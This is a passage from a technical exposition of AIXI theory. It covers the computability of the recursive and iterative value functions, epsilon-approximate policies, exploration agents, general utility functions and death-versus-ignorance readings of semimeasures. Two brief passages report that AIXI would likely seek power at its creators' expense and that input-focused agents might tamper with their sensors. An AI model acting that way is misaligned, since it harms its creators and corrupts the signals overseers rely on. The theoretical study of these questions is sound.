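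This also explains why AIXI's tendency to stop exploring isn't a problem in μ, where it expects to lose almost nothing by trying something else. In the examples where AIXI stopped too soon, it had a satisfactory reward to lose.

If π is computable but not optimal, the argument produces no contradiction, but the value of deviating from π still gives a lower limit on its error. At late steps in μ, π falls short of the best value under ξ by almost w(μ) or more. The program for μ contains a copy of π, so w(μ) is roughly 2^(−K(π)), up to a constant factor. A program that stays within a millionth of the best value must therefore be at least about 20 bits long, give or take a constant. This requirement is very weak, so this proof alone does not exclude good computable approximations.

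### From probabilities to values

To choose an action, AIXI needs the probability of each percept e given the history h. This probability is ξ(he)/ξ(h), where he is h followed by e. A computer can approximate both ξ(he) and ξ(h) from below, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also notes for the mixture, but the estimated ratio can rise or fall. Successive estimates might be 0.010/0.020 = 0.50, 0.011/0.030 = 0.37 and 0.024/0.031 = 0.77. The estimated ratios converge because ξ(h) is positive, so AIXI's predictions are limit computable. Solomonoff's are too, for the same reason.

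The next step is to combine these probabilities into a value, and here the definition matters. The value used so far multiplies each reward by the probability of the history up to that reward:

V = (1/Γₜ) · Σ γₖrₖ · ν(eₜ…eₖ | hₜ, aₜ…aₖ), summed over all steps k ≥ t and all percepts eₜ…eₖ

Leike and Hutter call this the recursive value function, because one can also write it as the next reward plus the value of what follows. In his 2005 book, Hutter used an iterative value function instead. It takes some last step m, adds up all the rewards to that point, and multiplies the total by the probability of the whole history up to m:

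W = (1/Γₜ) · lim(m → ∞) Σ (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) · ν(eₜ…eₘ | hₜ, aₜ…aₘ), summed over all percepts eₜ…eₘ

The expectimax formula given earlier has this form, which naturally extends the search methods that programs use for games such as chess. The two definitions agree if the environment never ends. But AIXI's class contains semimeasures, which allow the history to end, and the iterative definition then counts only the rewards in histories that never end.

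Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a tiny reward, and then the environment continues forever with rewards of 0. The values below use a discount of 0.9 and a tiny reward of 0.001.

| First action | Reward | What follows | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | the environment ends | 0.1 | 0 |
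| β | 0.001 | rewards of 0 forever | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

An agent that maximises the iterative value takes β and gets a thousandth of the reward it could have had. The tiny reward can be any positive amount, however small. The earlier example with a cautious and a greedy action shows the same effect. The always-greedy policy has a recursive value of 1/3, but its iterative value is 0 because the chance that the history lasts m steps is only 2^(−m).

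The iterative value is also harder to compute. Suppose an action starts a program and gives a reward of 1 each time the program prints a symbol, and the environment ends if the program stops printing. Once the program has printed 100 symbols, the recursive value of this action with a discount of 0.9 is at least 0.99997, whatever happens later. The iterative value is 1 if the program prints forever and 0 if it stops after a billion symbols. No finite part of the output can show whether the program will print forever, which is a Π⁰₂ question.

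Looking one step further ahead never lowers the recursive sum, since no reward is negative. A computer can therefore approach that sum from below, and dividing it by ξ(h) · Γₜ gives a limit-computable value. In the iterative sum, a further step may add a reward but may also remove histories that have ended, so the iterative value is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. The difference disappears for an agent with a finite lifetime, since m is then fixed and there is no limit to take.

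Leike and Hutter found a similar difference for prediction. If one removes from Solomonoff's mixture all programs that print only finitely many symbols, the resulting mixture is not limit computable, at least on some machines.

### Ties between actions

Even if the value of each action is limit-computable, AIXI has to pick the action with the highest value. If action α is worth 0.6 and action β is worth 0.5, the computer's estimates eventually become close enough that α always ranks first, and its guess settles on α. If both are worth exactly 0.5, the estimates may alternate forever between ranking α first and ranking β first, so the guess may never settle, even though either action would be optimal.

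A fixed rule such as "take α in a tie" does not remove the difficulty, because the computer must still detect the tie. "α is worth more than β" is a Σ⁰₂ statement, and "α is worth at least as much as β" is a Π⁰₂ statement. A policy that depends on both kinds of statement is in Δ⁰₃, which is the general upper bound for exact AIXI with the recursive value.

Leike and Hutter show that determining whether two actions tie can be this hard. They mix infinitely many environments in which the agent may see n ones followed by a zero, after which it chooses between α and β. Action β always pays 1 forever. When their construction is applied to the question of whether program n prints forever, α pays 1 forever in the i-th environment if the program prints at least i symbols, and nothing otherwise. The two actions are worth the same if the program prints forever, and α is worth less if it does not. An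 agent that favours α in ties therefore takes α if and only if the program prints forever, so its policy gives the answer to a Π⁰₂ question.

The example is limited because its mixture is a specially built environment, not AIXI's universal mixture. The difficulty also comes entirely from the rule for breaking ties. An agent that broke ties in favour of β would always take β, which is optimal in this environment and trivial to compute. The possible loss is also tiny. If the program prints 20 symbols and then stops, the value of α is less than a millionth below that of β.

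### Settling for nearly the best action

Ties stop being a problem if small losses are acceptable. One method is to keep the current guess unless another action's estimated value is higher by more than δ. Once all the estimates are within δ/4 of their final values, each change of guess must raise the true value by at least δ/2. Since values are between 0 and 1, the guess can then change only finitely many more times, and the action it settles on has a value within δ of the best. Leike and Hutter instead compare approximate values on a grid with spacing ε/2, which has the same effect.

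Small losses can add up, because each comparison assumes that the agent will act optimally afterwards. Suppose an agent can go now and get 1 at every step, or wait one step, get nothing, and then go. With a discount of 0.9, going is worth 1 and waiting once is worth 0.9. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.11 at every step may wait now, face the same choice again, and wait forever, which is worth 0. Leike and Hutter's proof allows an error of up to ε at each step without adding the errors up, but allowing a smaller error fixes this. With a discount of 0.9, an error of ε/10 at each step is small enough, and an error of ε · 2^(−t) at step t works for every discount.

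This repair leads to the main positive result. For every universal mixture and every ε > 0, there is a limit-computable policy whose recursive value under the mixture is always within ε of AIXI's. The agent can have an infinite horizon, and ε can shrink over time at any computable rate. If ε shrinks like 2^(−t), the policy's value under the mixture approaches the best possible value very quickly.

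A program of this kind is called an anytime algorithm. An agent can interrupt it at any time and take its current guess as the action, and with more computing time the guess eventually becomes a good one. But the agent cannot tell from the program how good the current guess is, and a real agent has to act by some deadline. If at every step it uses the guess reached after a million stages, or after any other computable number, its policy is computable. The argument about μ then applies, so there are histories at which the policy falls short of the best value under the mixture by almost w(μ) or more.

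AIXI is hard to approximate partly because it doesn't know the environment. AIMU, the agent that knows the true environment μ, can compute a policy within ε of the best if μ is computable, never ends, and has a computable discount function. It only has to look ahead over the effective horizon for ε/2. If the probabilities of all percepts add up to 1, being able to approximate them from below is enough to make μ computable. For example, if there are two percepts and a program has found 0.60 of the probability for one and 0.39 for the other, the first can have at most 0.61. This doesn't work for the mixture ξ, because its probabilities add up to less than 1 by an unknown amount.

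Approximating AIMU to within ε is computable but can still be impractical. With a discount of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, AIMU has to look 29 steps ahead, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible histories if there are two actions and two percepts. Exact AIMU is limit computable but not computable in general, because it also has to deal with ties.

### Results for every machine and for particular machines

The table lists the results for AIXI. With a finite lifetime, the agent adds up its rewards without a discount until a fixed last step m. For any single m, only finitely many histories matter, and a program could store the best action for each in a lookup table. The results therefore treat m as an input, so one method has to work for every lifetime. The levels in the columns for every machine are upper limits on the difficulty. Those in the columns for some machines are lower limits, which Leike and Hutter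 proved for a machine they built for the purpose.

| Value function | Lifetime | Exact AIXI, every machine | Exact AIXI, some machines | Within ε, every machine | Within ε, some machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | infinite | Δ⁰₄ | Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₃ | Π⁰₂-hard |
| Iterative | finite | Δ⁰₃ | Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂ | Σ⁰₁-hard |
| Recursive | infinite | Δ⁰₃ | Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂ | Σ⁰₁-hard |
| Recursive | finite | Δ⁰₃ | Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂ | Σ⁰₁-hard |

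Accepting a loss of ε lowers the level by one in every row. With an infinite lifetime, switching from the iterative to the recursive value lowers it by one more, and both changes are needed to reach Δ⁰₂.

The hardness results use the same kind of construction as the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter add an environment ν to an ordinary mixture ξ. This environment copies ξ until the agent has seen a signal of n ones followed by a zero. After that, action α gives a reward of 1/2 forever. Action β gives a reward of 1 forever if program n halts, and otherwise the environment produces no more percepts. The new mixture is ½ · ν + ⅛ · ξ, so ν has a current weight of 0.8 when the signal appears.

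If program n stops, β is worth at least 0.8 and α at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. If it never stops, α is worth at least 0.4 and β at most 0.2. The two actions always differ by at least 0.2, so a policy within 1/9 of the best has to choose the right one. Its action after the signal for n would therefore show whether program n stops. No computer can determine this for every n, so no computer can produce such a policy for this machine. For the iterative value, β gives a reward of 1 only as long as a program keeps printing, which raises the difficulty to Π⁰₂.

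The only lower limit Leike and Hutter prove for every machine is that exact AIXI is not computable. Their other lower limits rely on specially chosen machines, and they acknowledge that they cannot strengthen the lower limits without further assumptions about the machine.

Both papers state in summary that AIXI is not limit computable. The table supports this for the iterative value with an infinite lifetime, on particular machines, because a Π⁰₂-hard policy cannot be limit computable. For the recursive value, exact AIXI is known to be Σ⁰₁-hard on some machines, which does not exclude limit computability. Wyeth and Hutter are more careful when they write that AIXI "may be as hard as" Δ⁰₃ without an ε-approximation.

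How closely a computer can approximate AIXI depends on how often ties occur. If ties occurred at only finitely many histories, a program could store an action for each of them, and its comparisons at all other histories would settle. Leike and Hutter leave open whether any universal mixture gives iterative AIXI infinitely many ties, and whether any gives it only finitely many.

The reflective version of AIXI avoids both obstacles in a different way. A reflective oracle can answer at random when two actions have equal value, and it turns every semimeasure into a probability measure, so no history ends. Wyeth and Hutter note that reflective AIXI has an anytime algorithm that uses random numbers, because some reflective oracles are limit computable. They consider this a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself, but it applies to a different agent, whose environment class includes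 environments that use the oracle.

### What the approximation inherits from AIXI

All these approximations achieve a value close to AIXI's in the mixture, but they may fall far short of the best value in the true environment, for the same reasons as AIXI. In the earlier two-armed example, the agent gives arm B a 0.05 probability of being good and has a discount of 0.9. Staying with arm A is worth 0.5 and trying B is worth 0.4915, so a policy within 0.001 of the best value under these beliefs can stay with A forever. If B is good, that policy loses 0.4 at every step, just as AIXI does.

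A cruder approximation might do better by accident. A policy within 0.01 of the best may either stay with A or try B, since the difference is only 0.0085. But the definition doesn't require it to try B, and if ε shrinks over time, trying B soon loses more than ε allows.

Like AIXI, any approximation whose ε shrinks to zero fails the weak condition in Orseau's corridor. Orseau's argument applies as long as the agent's estimate of its own value at the junction stays above some positive level, which it does once ε is small enough. The approximation therefore stops exploring and misses the later change.

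Leike states the positive result for every lower semicomputable prior, including dogmatic ones. A bad prior can make AIXI easier to imitate. In the earlier example, a dogmatic prior keeps AIXI on an arm that gives a reward of 0.5 although another gives 0.9. A one-line program that always pulls the first arm approximates AIXI perfectly in that environment, because it takes the same actions, but it gets little more than half of the attainable reward.

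### A limit-computable agent that explores enough

One can avoid this by approximating a different agent, BayesExp. It explores for a whole effective horizon whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold εₜ, and it meets the weak condition if the horizon grows more slowly than time. But it relies on exactly optimal policies for exploring and for collecting reward, so it has the same problem with ties. Leike and Hutter place it in Δ⁰₃. They do not know whether it is limit computable, but expect that it is not.

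Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, replaced both policies with approximations. Their agent works as follows at step t:

1. If the highest expected information gain over the next Hₜ(εₜ) steps is above εₜ, it follows a policy whose expected gain is within εₜ/2 of the highest, for that many steps.
2. Otherwise, it takes one action from a policy within 2^(−t) of the best value under the mixture.

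The expected gain is limit computable because it covers only a fixed number of steps. With an infinite discounted horizon, limit computability would no longer follow. Looking further ahead does not always increase the expected gain, so a computer could not approach it from below in the way it approaches the recursive value of a reward.

The threshold has to fall to zero, but not too fast. Leike and Hutter require that

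Hₜ(εₜ) / (t · εₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

The agent can expect to gain only a limited amount of information, so the number of exploratory bursts by step t is at most proportional to 1/εₜ. Each burst lasts about Hₜ(εₜ) steps. The ratio is therefore proportional to an upper limit on the share of its time that the agent spends exploring. With a discount of 0.9 and a threshold of 1/√t, it behaves like this:

| Step t | Threshold εₜ | Length of a burst | Hₜ(εₜ) / (t · εₜ) |
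|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 44 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 66 | 0.066 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 88 | 0.0088 |

A threshold of εₜ = 1/t would fall too fast, since t · εₜ would always be 1 while the bursts grew longer. With the discount γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)), no threshold works, because once εₜ is below 1/2, a burst takes more steps than the agent has already taken. This agrees with the earlier result that no deterministic policy can meet the weak condition with that discount.

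The proof that the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal follows Lattimore's proof for BayesExp. When the agent is not exploring, it has little left to learn about any policy within its horizon, so its predictions are accurate even for actions it rejects. The best policy under the mixture is therefore close to optimal in the true environment, and the additional error of 2^(−t) soon becomes negligible. When the agent does explore, it still expects to gain at least half the threshold in information, so it doesn't need many more bursts of exploration than BayesExp. The share of time it spends exploring therefore shrinks, and its average gap from optimal value goes to zero in every computable environment, including stochastic ones.

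An agent can therefore be both approximable and weakly asymptotically optimal. AIXI fails to converge because it lacks a rule that requires it to explore even when it expects to lose reward by doing so, not because it is too hard to compute. Making AIXI easier to compute therefore does not fix the problem. Adding the exploration rule does, but an agent that follows it may test a trap that AIXI would have avoided.

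No computable deterministic policy could achieve this, because each one fails the weak condition in some computable environment. There is also no level between computable and limit-computable policies. If a program can list every action that a policy takes at every history, the policy is computable, because one can wait for the action at the current history to appear. If a program can list every action that the policy rejects, the policy is also computable, because one can wait until only one action is left.

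## AIXI with other goals, and why the analysis turned to computability

AIXI's goal is always to maximise discounted reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter extended it to other goals. They argue that AIXI would probably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards its creators gave it, and that researchers should therefore study agents whose goals designers can specify directly. Their generalised agent has the same beliefs as AIXI but replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function u, which assigns a number to every complete history.

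### A utility for whole histories

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it sees both a red light and a blue light within its first ten steps, and 0 otherwise. Seeing a red light has no fixed value, because it matters only if the agent also sees a blue one.

The idea is older than Wyeth and Hutter's paper. Alex Mennen's 2012 post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* discussed an earlier proposal to replace the rewards with a single utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations. Mennen also described a problem with agents that care only about their input. If they could tamper with their sensors, they would make themselves observe good things instead of making good things happen. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions still depend only on the history, so they do not remove this problem.

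Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that receives a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action. Acting at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

To exclude such cases, they require the utility to be continuous. This means that as an infinite history unfolds, the utilities of all its possible continuations, including those that end, must approach the utility of the whole infinite history. A discounted sum of rewards meets this condition because late rewards carry almost no weight. The waiting example does not, because an agent that has waited a million steps can still get almost 1, while waiting forever gives 0.

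Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility. Their proof starts with a series of policies whose values approach the highest possible value. Since there are finitely many actions after each history, they can select policies from the series that agree on longer and longer histories and so converge to a limit policy. Because the utility is continuous, the limit policy has the highest value. Without continuity, the limit policy can be worse than the policies that converge to it. In the waiting example, "act at step 10", "act at step 100" and so on converge to "never act", which is the worst policy.

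Continuity also keeps the utility bounded, since there are finitely many actions and percepts. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that under certain assumptions, if an agent's utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. For example, if environments with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on give utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, each contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows forever.

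### Death or ignorance

The agent that wants to see both lights also needs a utility for histories that end early. Suppose a program in the mixture shows a red light at step 3 and then never produces another percept. If utility is a sum of rewards, we can add up the rewards received before the end, but for a general utility function we have to decide what the unfinished history is worth, which depends on how we interpret its ending.

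Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of death. They prove that replacing death with a permanent state of reward 0 would not change the value of any policy.

Because dying is worth 0, subtracting a constant from every reward can change whether an agent chooses to live. Suppose an agent that knows its environment can live on with a reward of 0.6 per step or take an action that ends the history. Living is worth 0.6, so it lives. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −0.4 and dying is still worth 0, so it chooses to die. In an environment that never ends, the subtraction would not change its choices. Martin and colleagues prove that such an agent seeks certain death whenever all rewards are negative and it has an action that leads to certain death.

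They also find that AIXI becomes increasingly confident that it will survive, even if it is in constant danger. It receives percepts only while it is alive, so every percept is evidence of safety. Suppose it initially gives equal weight to a safe environment and to one with a 10% chance of death at each step. If it is still alive after 50 steps, the dangerous environment's weight has fallen to about 0.5%, because the chance of surviving that long there is only about 0.005. But AIXI can still believe that an action it never takes would be fatal, which is the same problem the dogmatic prior causes.

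Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They suggest it may instead represent ignorance. On this reading, a program that stops printing has no further predictions to make, but the world continues.

Wyeth gives his reasons in an informal post, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. In the universal mixture, histories are likely to end at points that are simple to describe. Some of these points may coincide with the destruction of the agent's hardware, but many are unrelated to it. AIXI could also expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its history to end. For example, it might predict that it will receive blank percepts forever and that its actions will no longer have any effect.

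### Worst-case values and the Choquet integral

If missing probability represents ignorance, the agent no longer has a single probability for each event. Suppose there are two possible percepts, A and B, and the mixture gives A a probability of 1/2 and B a probability of 1/4. The missing quarter could be divided between them in any way, so the probability of A could be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. A credal set is the set of all probability distributions that fit what the agent knows. Here it contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the mixture does.

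If histories that begin with A have a utility of 0.8 and those that begin with B have a utility of 0.4, the expected utility is between 0.6 and 0.7. A cautious agent uses the lower bound, 0.6, and follows the max-min rule, which picks the policy with the best worst case.

The Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954, gives the lower number directly. For a utility that is never negative, it is

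∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, from b = 0 upwards

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν gives to the event that the utility is at least b. With an ordinary probability distribution, this formula gives the ordinary expected value. In the example, every history has a utility of at least 0.4, so the event has probability 1 for b up to 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.8, only the histories that begin with A qualify, so the probability is 0.5. The integral is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6.

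The first term uses a probability of 1 for "A or B", although the separate probabilities of A and B add up to only 0.75. The agent is certain that one of them will come, but does not know how to divide the remaining 0.25 between them.

If there is also a third possible percept, C, which has a utility of 0 and is not predicted by any program, the agent can no longer be sure of getting A or B. For b up to 0.4, the probability therefore falls to 0.75. The integral becomes 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, because in the worst case the missing quarter of the probability goes to C. Interpreting the missing probability as the chance of death gives the same result if an ended history has a utility of 0.

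Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet integral always equals an ordinary expected utility in which an ended history is worth as much as its worst possible continuation. In the two-light example, a history that ends after only the red light is worth 0, because the blue light might never have come. A history that ends after both lights have appeared is worth 1.

If rewards are discounted, never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the Choquet integral equals the recursive value function. We can therefore interpret AIXI as an agent that assumes the worst where its hypotheses make no prediction, and this interpretation doesn't change its actions. But interpreting a missing prediction as death also allows utilities that no Choquet integral can express, such as one that makes death worse than anything that could happen in life.

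### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment shows how much the reading can matter. It is the earlier environment with a cautious and a greedy action, now with its original rewards. The cautious action gives 1. The greedy action gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1.

The policy that always takes the safe action is worth 1. The policy that always takes the risky action reaches its t-th reward with probability 2^(−t), and that reward has a weight of 2^(−t). Under the death reading its value is therefore

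2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

and the agent should play safe.

Under the ignorance reading, the agent also counts the rewards it might get after the predictions stop. If only rewards of 1 and 2 are possible, the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. There is a 1/2 chance that the predictions stop at the first step, when all the weight remains, a 1/4 chance that they stop at the second, when half remains, and so on. This adds 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, for a total of 4/3. The agent should now take the risk, because the safe policy already gives the lowest possible reward at every step.

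| Treatment of missing probability | Possible rewards | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, keeping earlier rewards | 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1, 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, rescaled probabilities | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |

The environment in the third row is the same and still never gives a reward of 0. Merely allowing for that reward makes the worst-case agent play safe, so its choice can depend on percepts that no hypothesis predicts. However, adding a constant to every reward does not change this agent's choice. Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the second row changes the two values to 0 and 1/3, and the risky policy is still better by 1/3. Under the death reading, the same subtraction also gives 0 and 1/3, but this reverses the agent's choice.

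In the last row, the agent ignores programs that make no prediction and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. It then expects 2 at every step. This is the right value if those programs just failed to predict, but the agent will be reckless if the missing predictions indicated a real danger.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. Wyeth's post is more critical and finds no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism, though it mentions a possible technical one. If a history is simple to describe, there may be a short program that behaves normally throughout that history and then produces the worst percepts available. The universal mixture gives such a program considerable weight. But a similar program could produce the best percepts, so the argument supports optimism as well.

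### How computable the new values are

The worst-case reading has an advantage in computability. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a computer can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility from below, it can also approximate from below the highest worst-case value that any policy has at the start.

The computer looks n steps ahead and assigns each history the lowest utility still possible after it. This lower bound never falls as n grows, because longer histories leave fewer possible futures. The computer's estimates of the mixture's probabilities also never decrease. It can therefore evaluate more policies over time and keep the highest value found so far, which never exceeds the true highest value.

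This can fail under the death reading. The probability that a history ends at a given point is the probability of reaching that point minus the probability of continuing past it. As the computer finds further percepts, it may have to lower its estimate of the chance of death. If all rewards are zero or negative, for example, each further percept can only reduce the total, so the computer approaches the value from above.

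A value that a computer can approximate from above is still limit computable, so this example stays within Δ⁰₂. Leike and Hutter's method for building a policy within ε of the best needs only a limit-computable value. Wyeth and Hutter therefore note that their stronger result does not directly improve on the earlier one. Their result can help prove that AIXItl, the computable version that relies on proofs about programs, converges to AIXI, but this depends on the strength of the proof system.

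Updating on percepts turns the probabilities into ratios, which in general a computer can't approximate from below. The agent can avoid this problem by comparing its actions without dividing, because the divisor is the same for every action.

The theorems do not show how much utility the agent will get in the true environment. A discounted sum of rewards is one of the permitted utilities, so the agent can still stay with the worse of two arms or stop exploring Orseau's corridor too soon.

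Asymptotic optimality has no obvious definition for a general utility. Because the utility is continuous, the best and worst utilities still possible after t steps get closer together as t grows, so the gap between the best policy and any other goes to zero however the other policy acts. With discounted rewards, dividing the gap by the total weight of the remaining rewards avoids this problem, but a general utility has no such weight. One could instead divide by the difference between the best and worst utilities still possible, but this difference may reach zero, as it does after step 10 in the example with the two lights.

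### The stated reasons for studying computability

Leike and Hutter studied AIXI's computability in a 2015 paper because they hold that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable. Otherwise, they write at the start of the paper, it would be "useless to guide practical research".

This aim also determined their choice of value function. They adopted the recursive version mainly because it is easier to compute, and declined to discuss whether it is reasonable to assume that an environment might end. In their conclusion, they say their goal was a limit-computable perfect agent. They do not give AIXI's failure to converge as a reason for the work, although they already knew that a bad prior could ruin its performance and cite their own paper on bad priors.

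Wyeth and Hutter come closer to connecting convergence with computability. In their introduction, they mention that convergence is difficult to prove without the usual assumptions about the environment. Soon afterwards, they say they want to find out which properties of AIXI carry over to general utilities, and give computability as an example. They do not say that they study computability because convergence is hard to prove.

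The idea that researchers turned to computability because AIXI does not converge is an inference, and Wyeth doesn't state it in his posts either. *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations*, a list of research questions that he compiled during his doctoral work, gives two other reasons for studying computability. The first is that AIXI's beliefs cannot represent a copy of AIXI, and computability results help explain how it can reason about agents like itself. The second is that these results show how tractable AIXI's approximations are. *AIXI with general utility functions*, his announcement of the paper with Hutter, presents the link between computability and imprecise probability as a surprising finding.

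### How well the inference holds up

The best evidence for the inference is that the upper bounds on AIXI's computability hold for every universal prior, while its performance depends on the prior. A researcher can therefore prove results about AIXI's computability without first defending a choice of universal Turing machine.

This advantage is only partial. Most of the lower bounds apply only to specially built machines, so it is not known exactly how hard AIXI is to compute on an ordinary one. On-policy convergence also holds for every prior, so computability is not the only subject with such general results.

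A computability result cannot replace a guarantee of convergence, because two policies can be equally easy to approximate even if one earns twice as much reward as the other. Studying computability would therefore be a poor way to find out how well AIXI performs.

Limit computability is also a weak standard for practical usefulness, Leike and Hutter's stated concern, because it sets no limit on computing time. It may be necessary for an ideal that guides practice, but it is far from sufficient. *From AGI to ASI* notes that brute-force versions of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence, and considers them more interesting in theory than in practice.

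Researchers have also kept working on convergence. In 2015, Leike and Hutter built a limit-computable agent that explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that exploration methods such as Thompson sampling can alleviate AIXI's failure to converge. The proof for AIQI appeared in 2026. Wyeth's list of open problems includes extending AIXI's convergence results to general utilities, at least for beliefs whose probabilities add up to 1. He also proposes studying whether agents that predict their own actions converge to optimal behaviour.

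Wyeth and Hutter's paper contains no theorem about performance, perhaps because convergence is hard to prove. But the reasons they and Leike give for studying computability would still apply if AIXI did converge. Even an agent certain to reach optimal behaviour would be of little practical use if no computer could approximate it.
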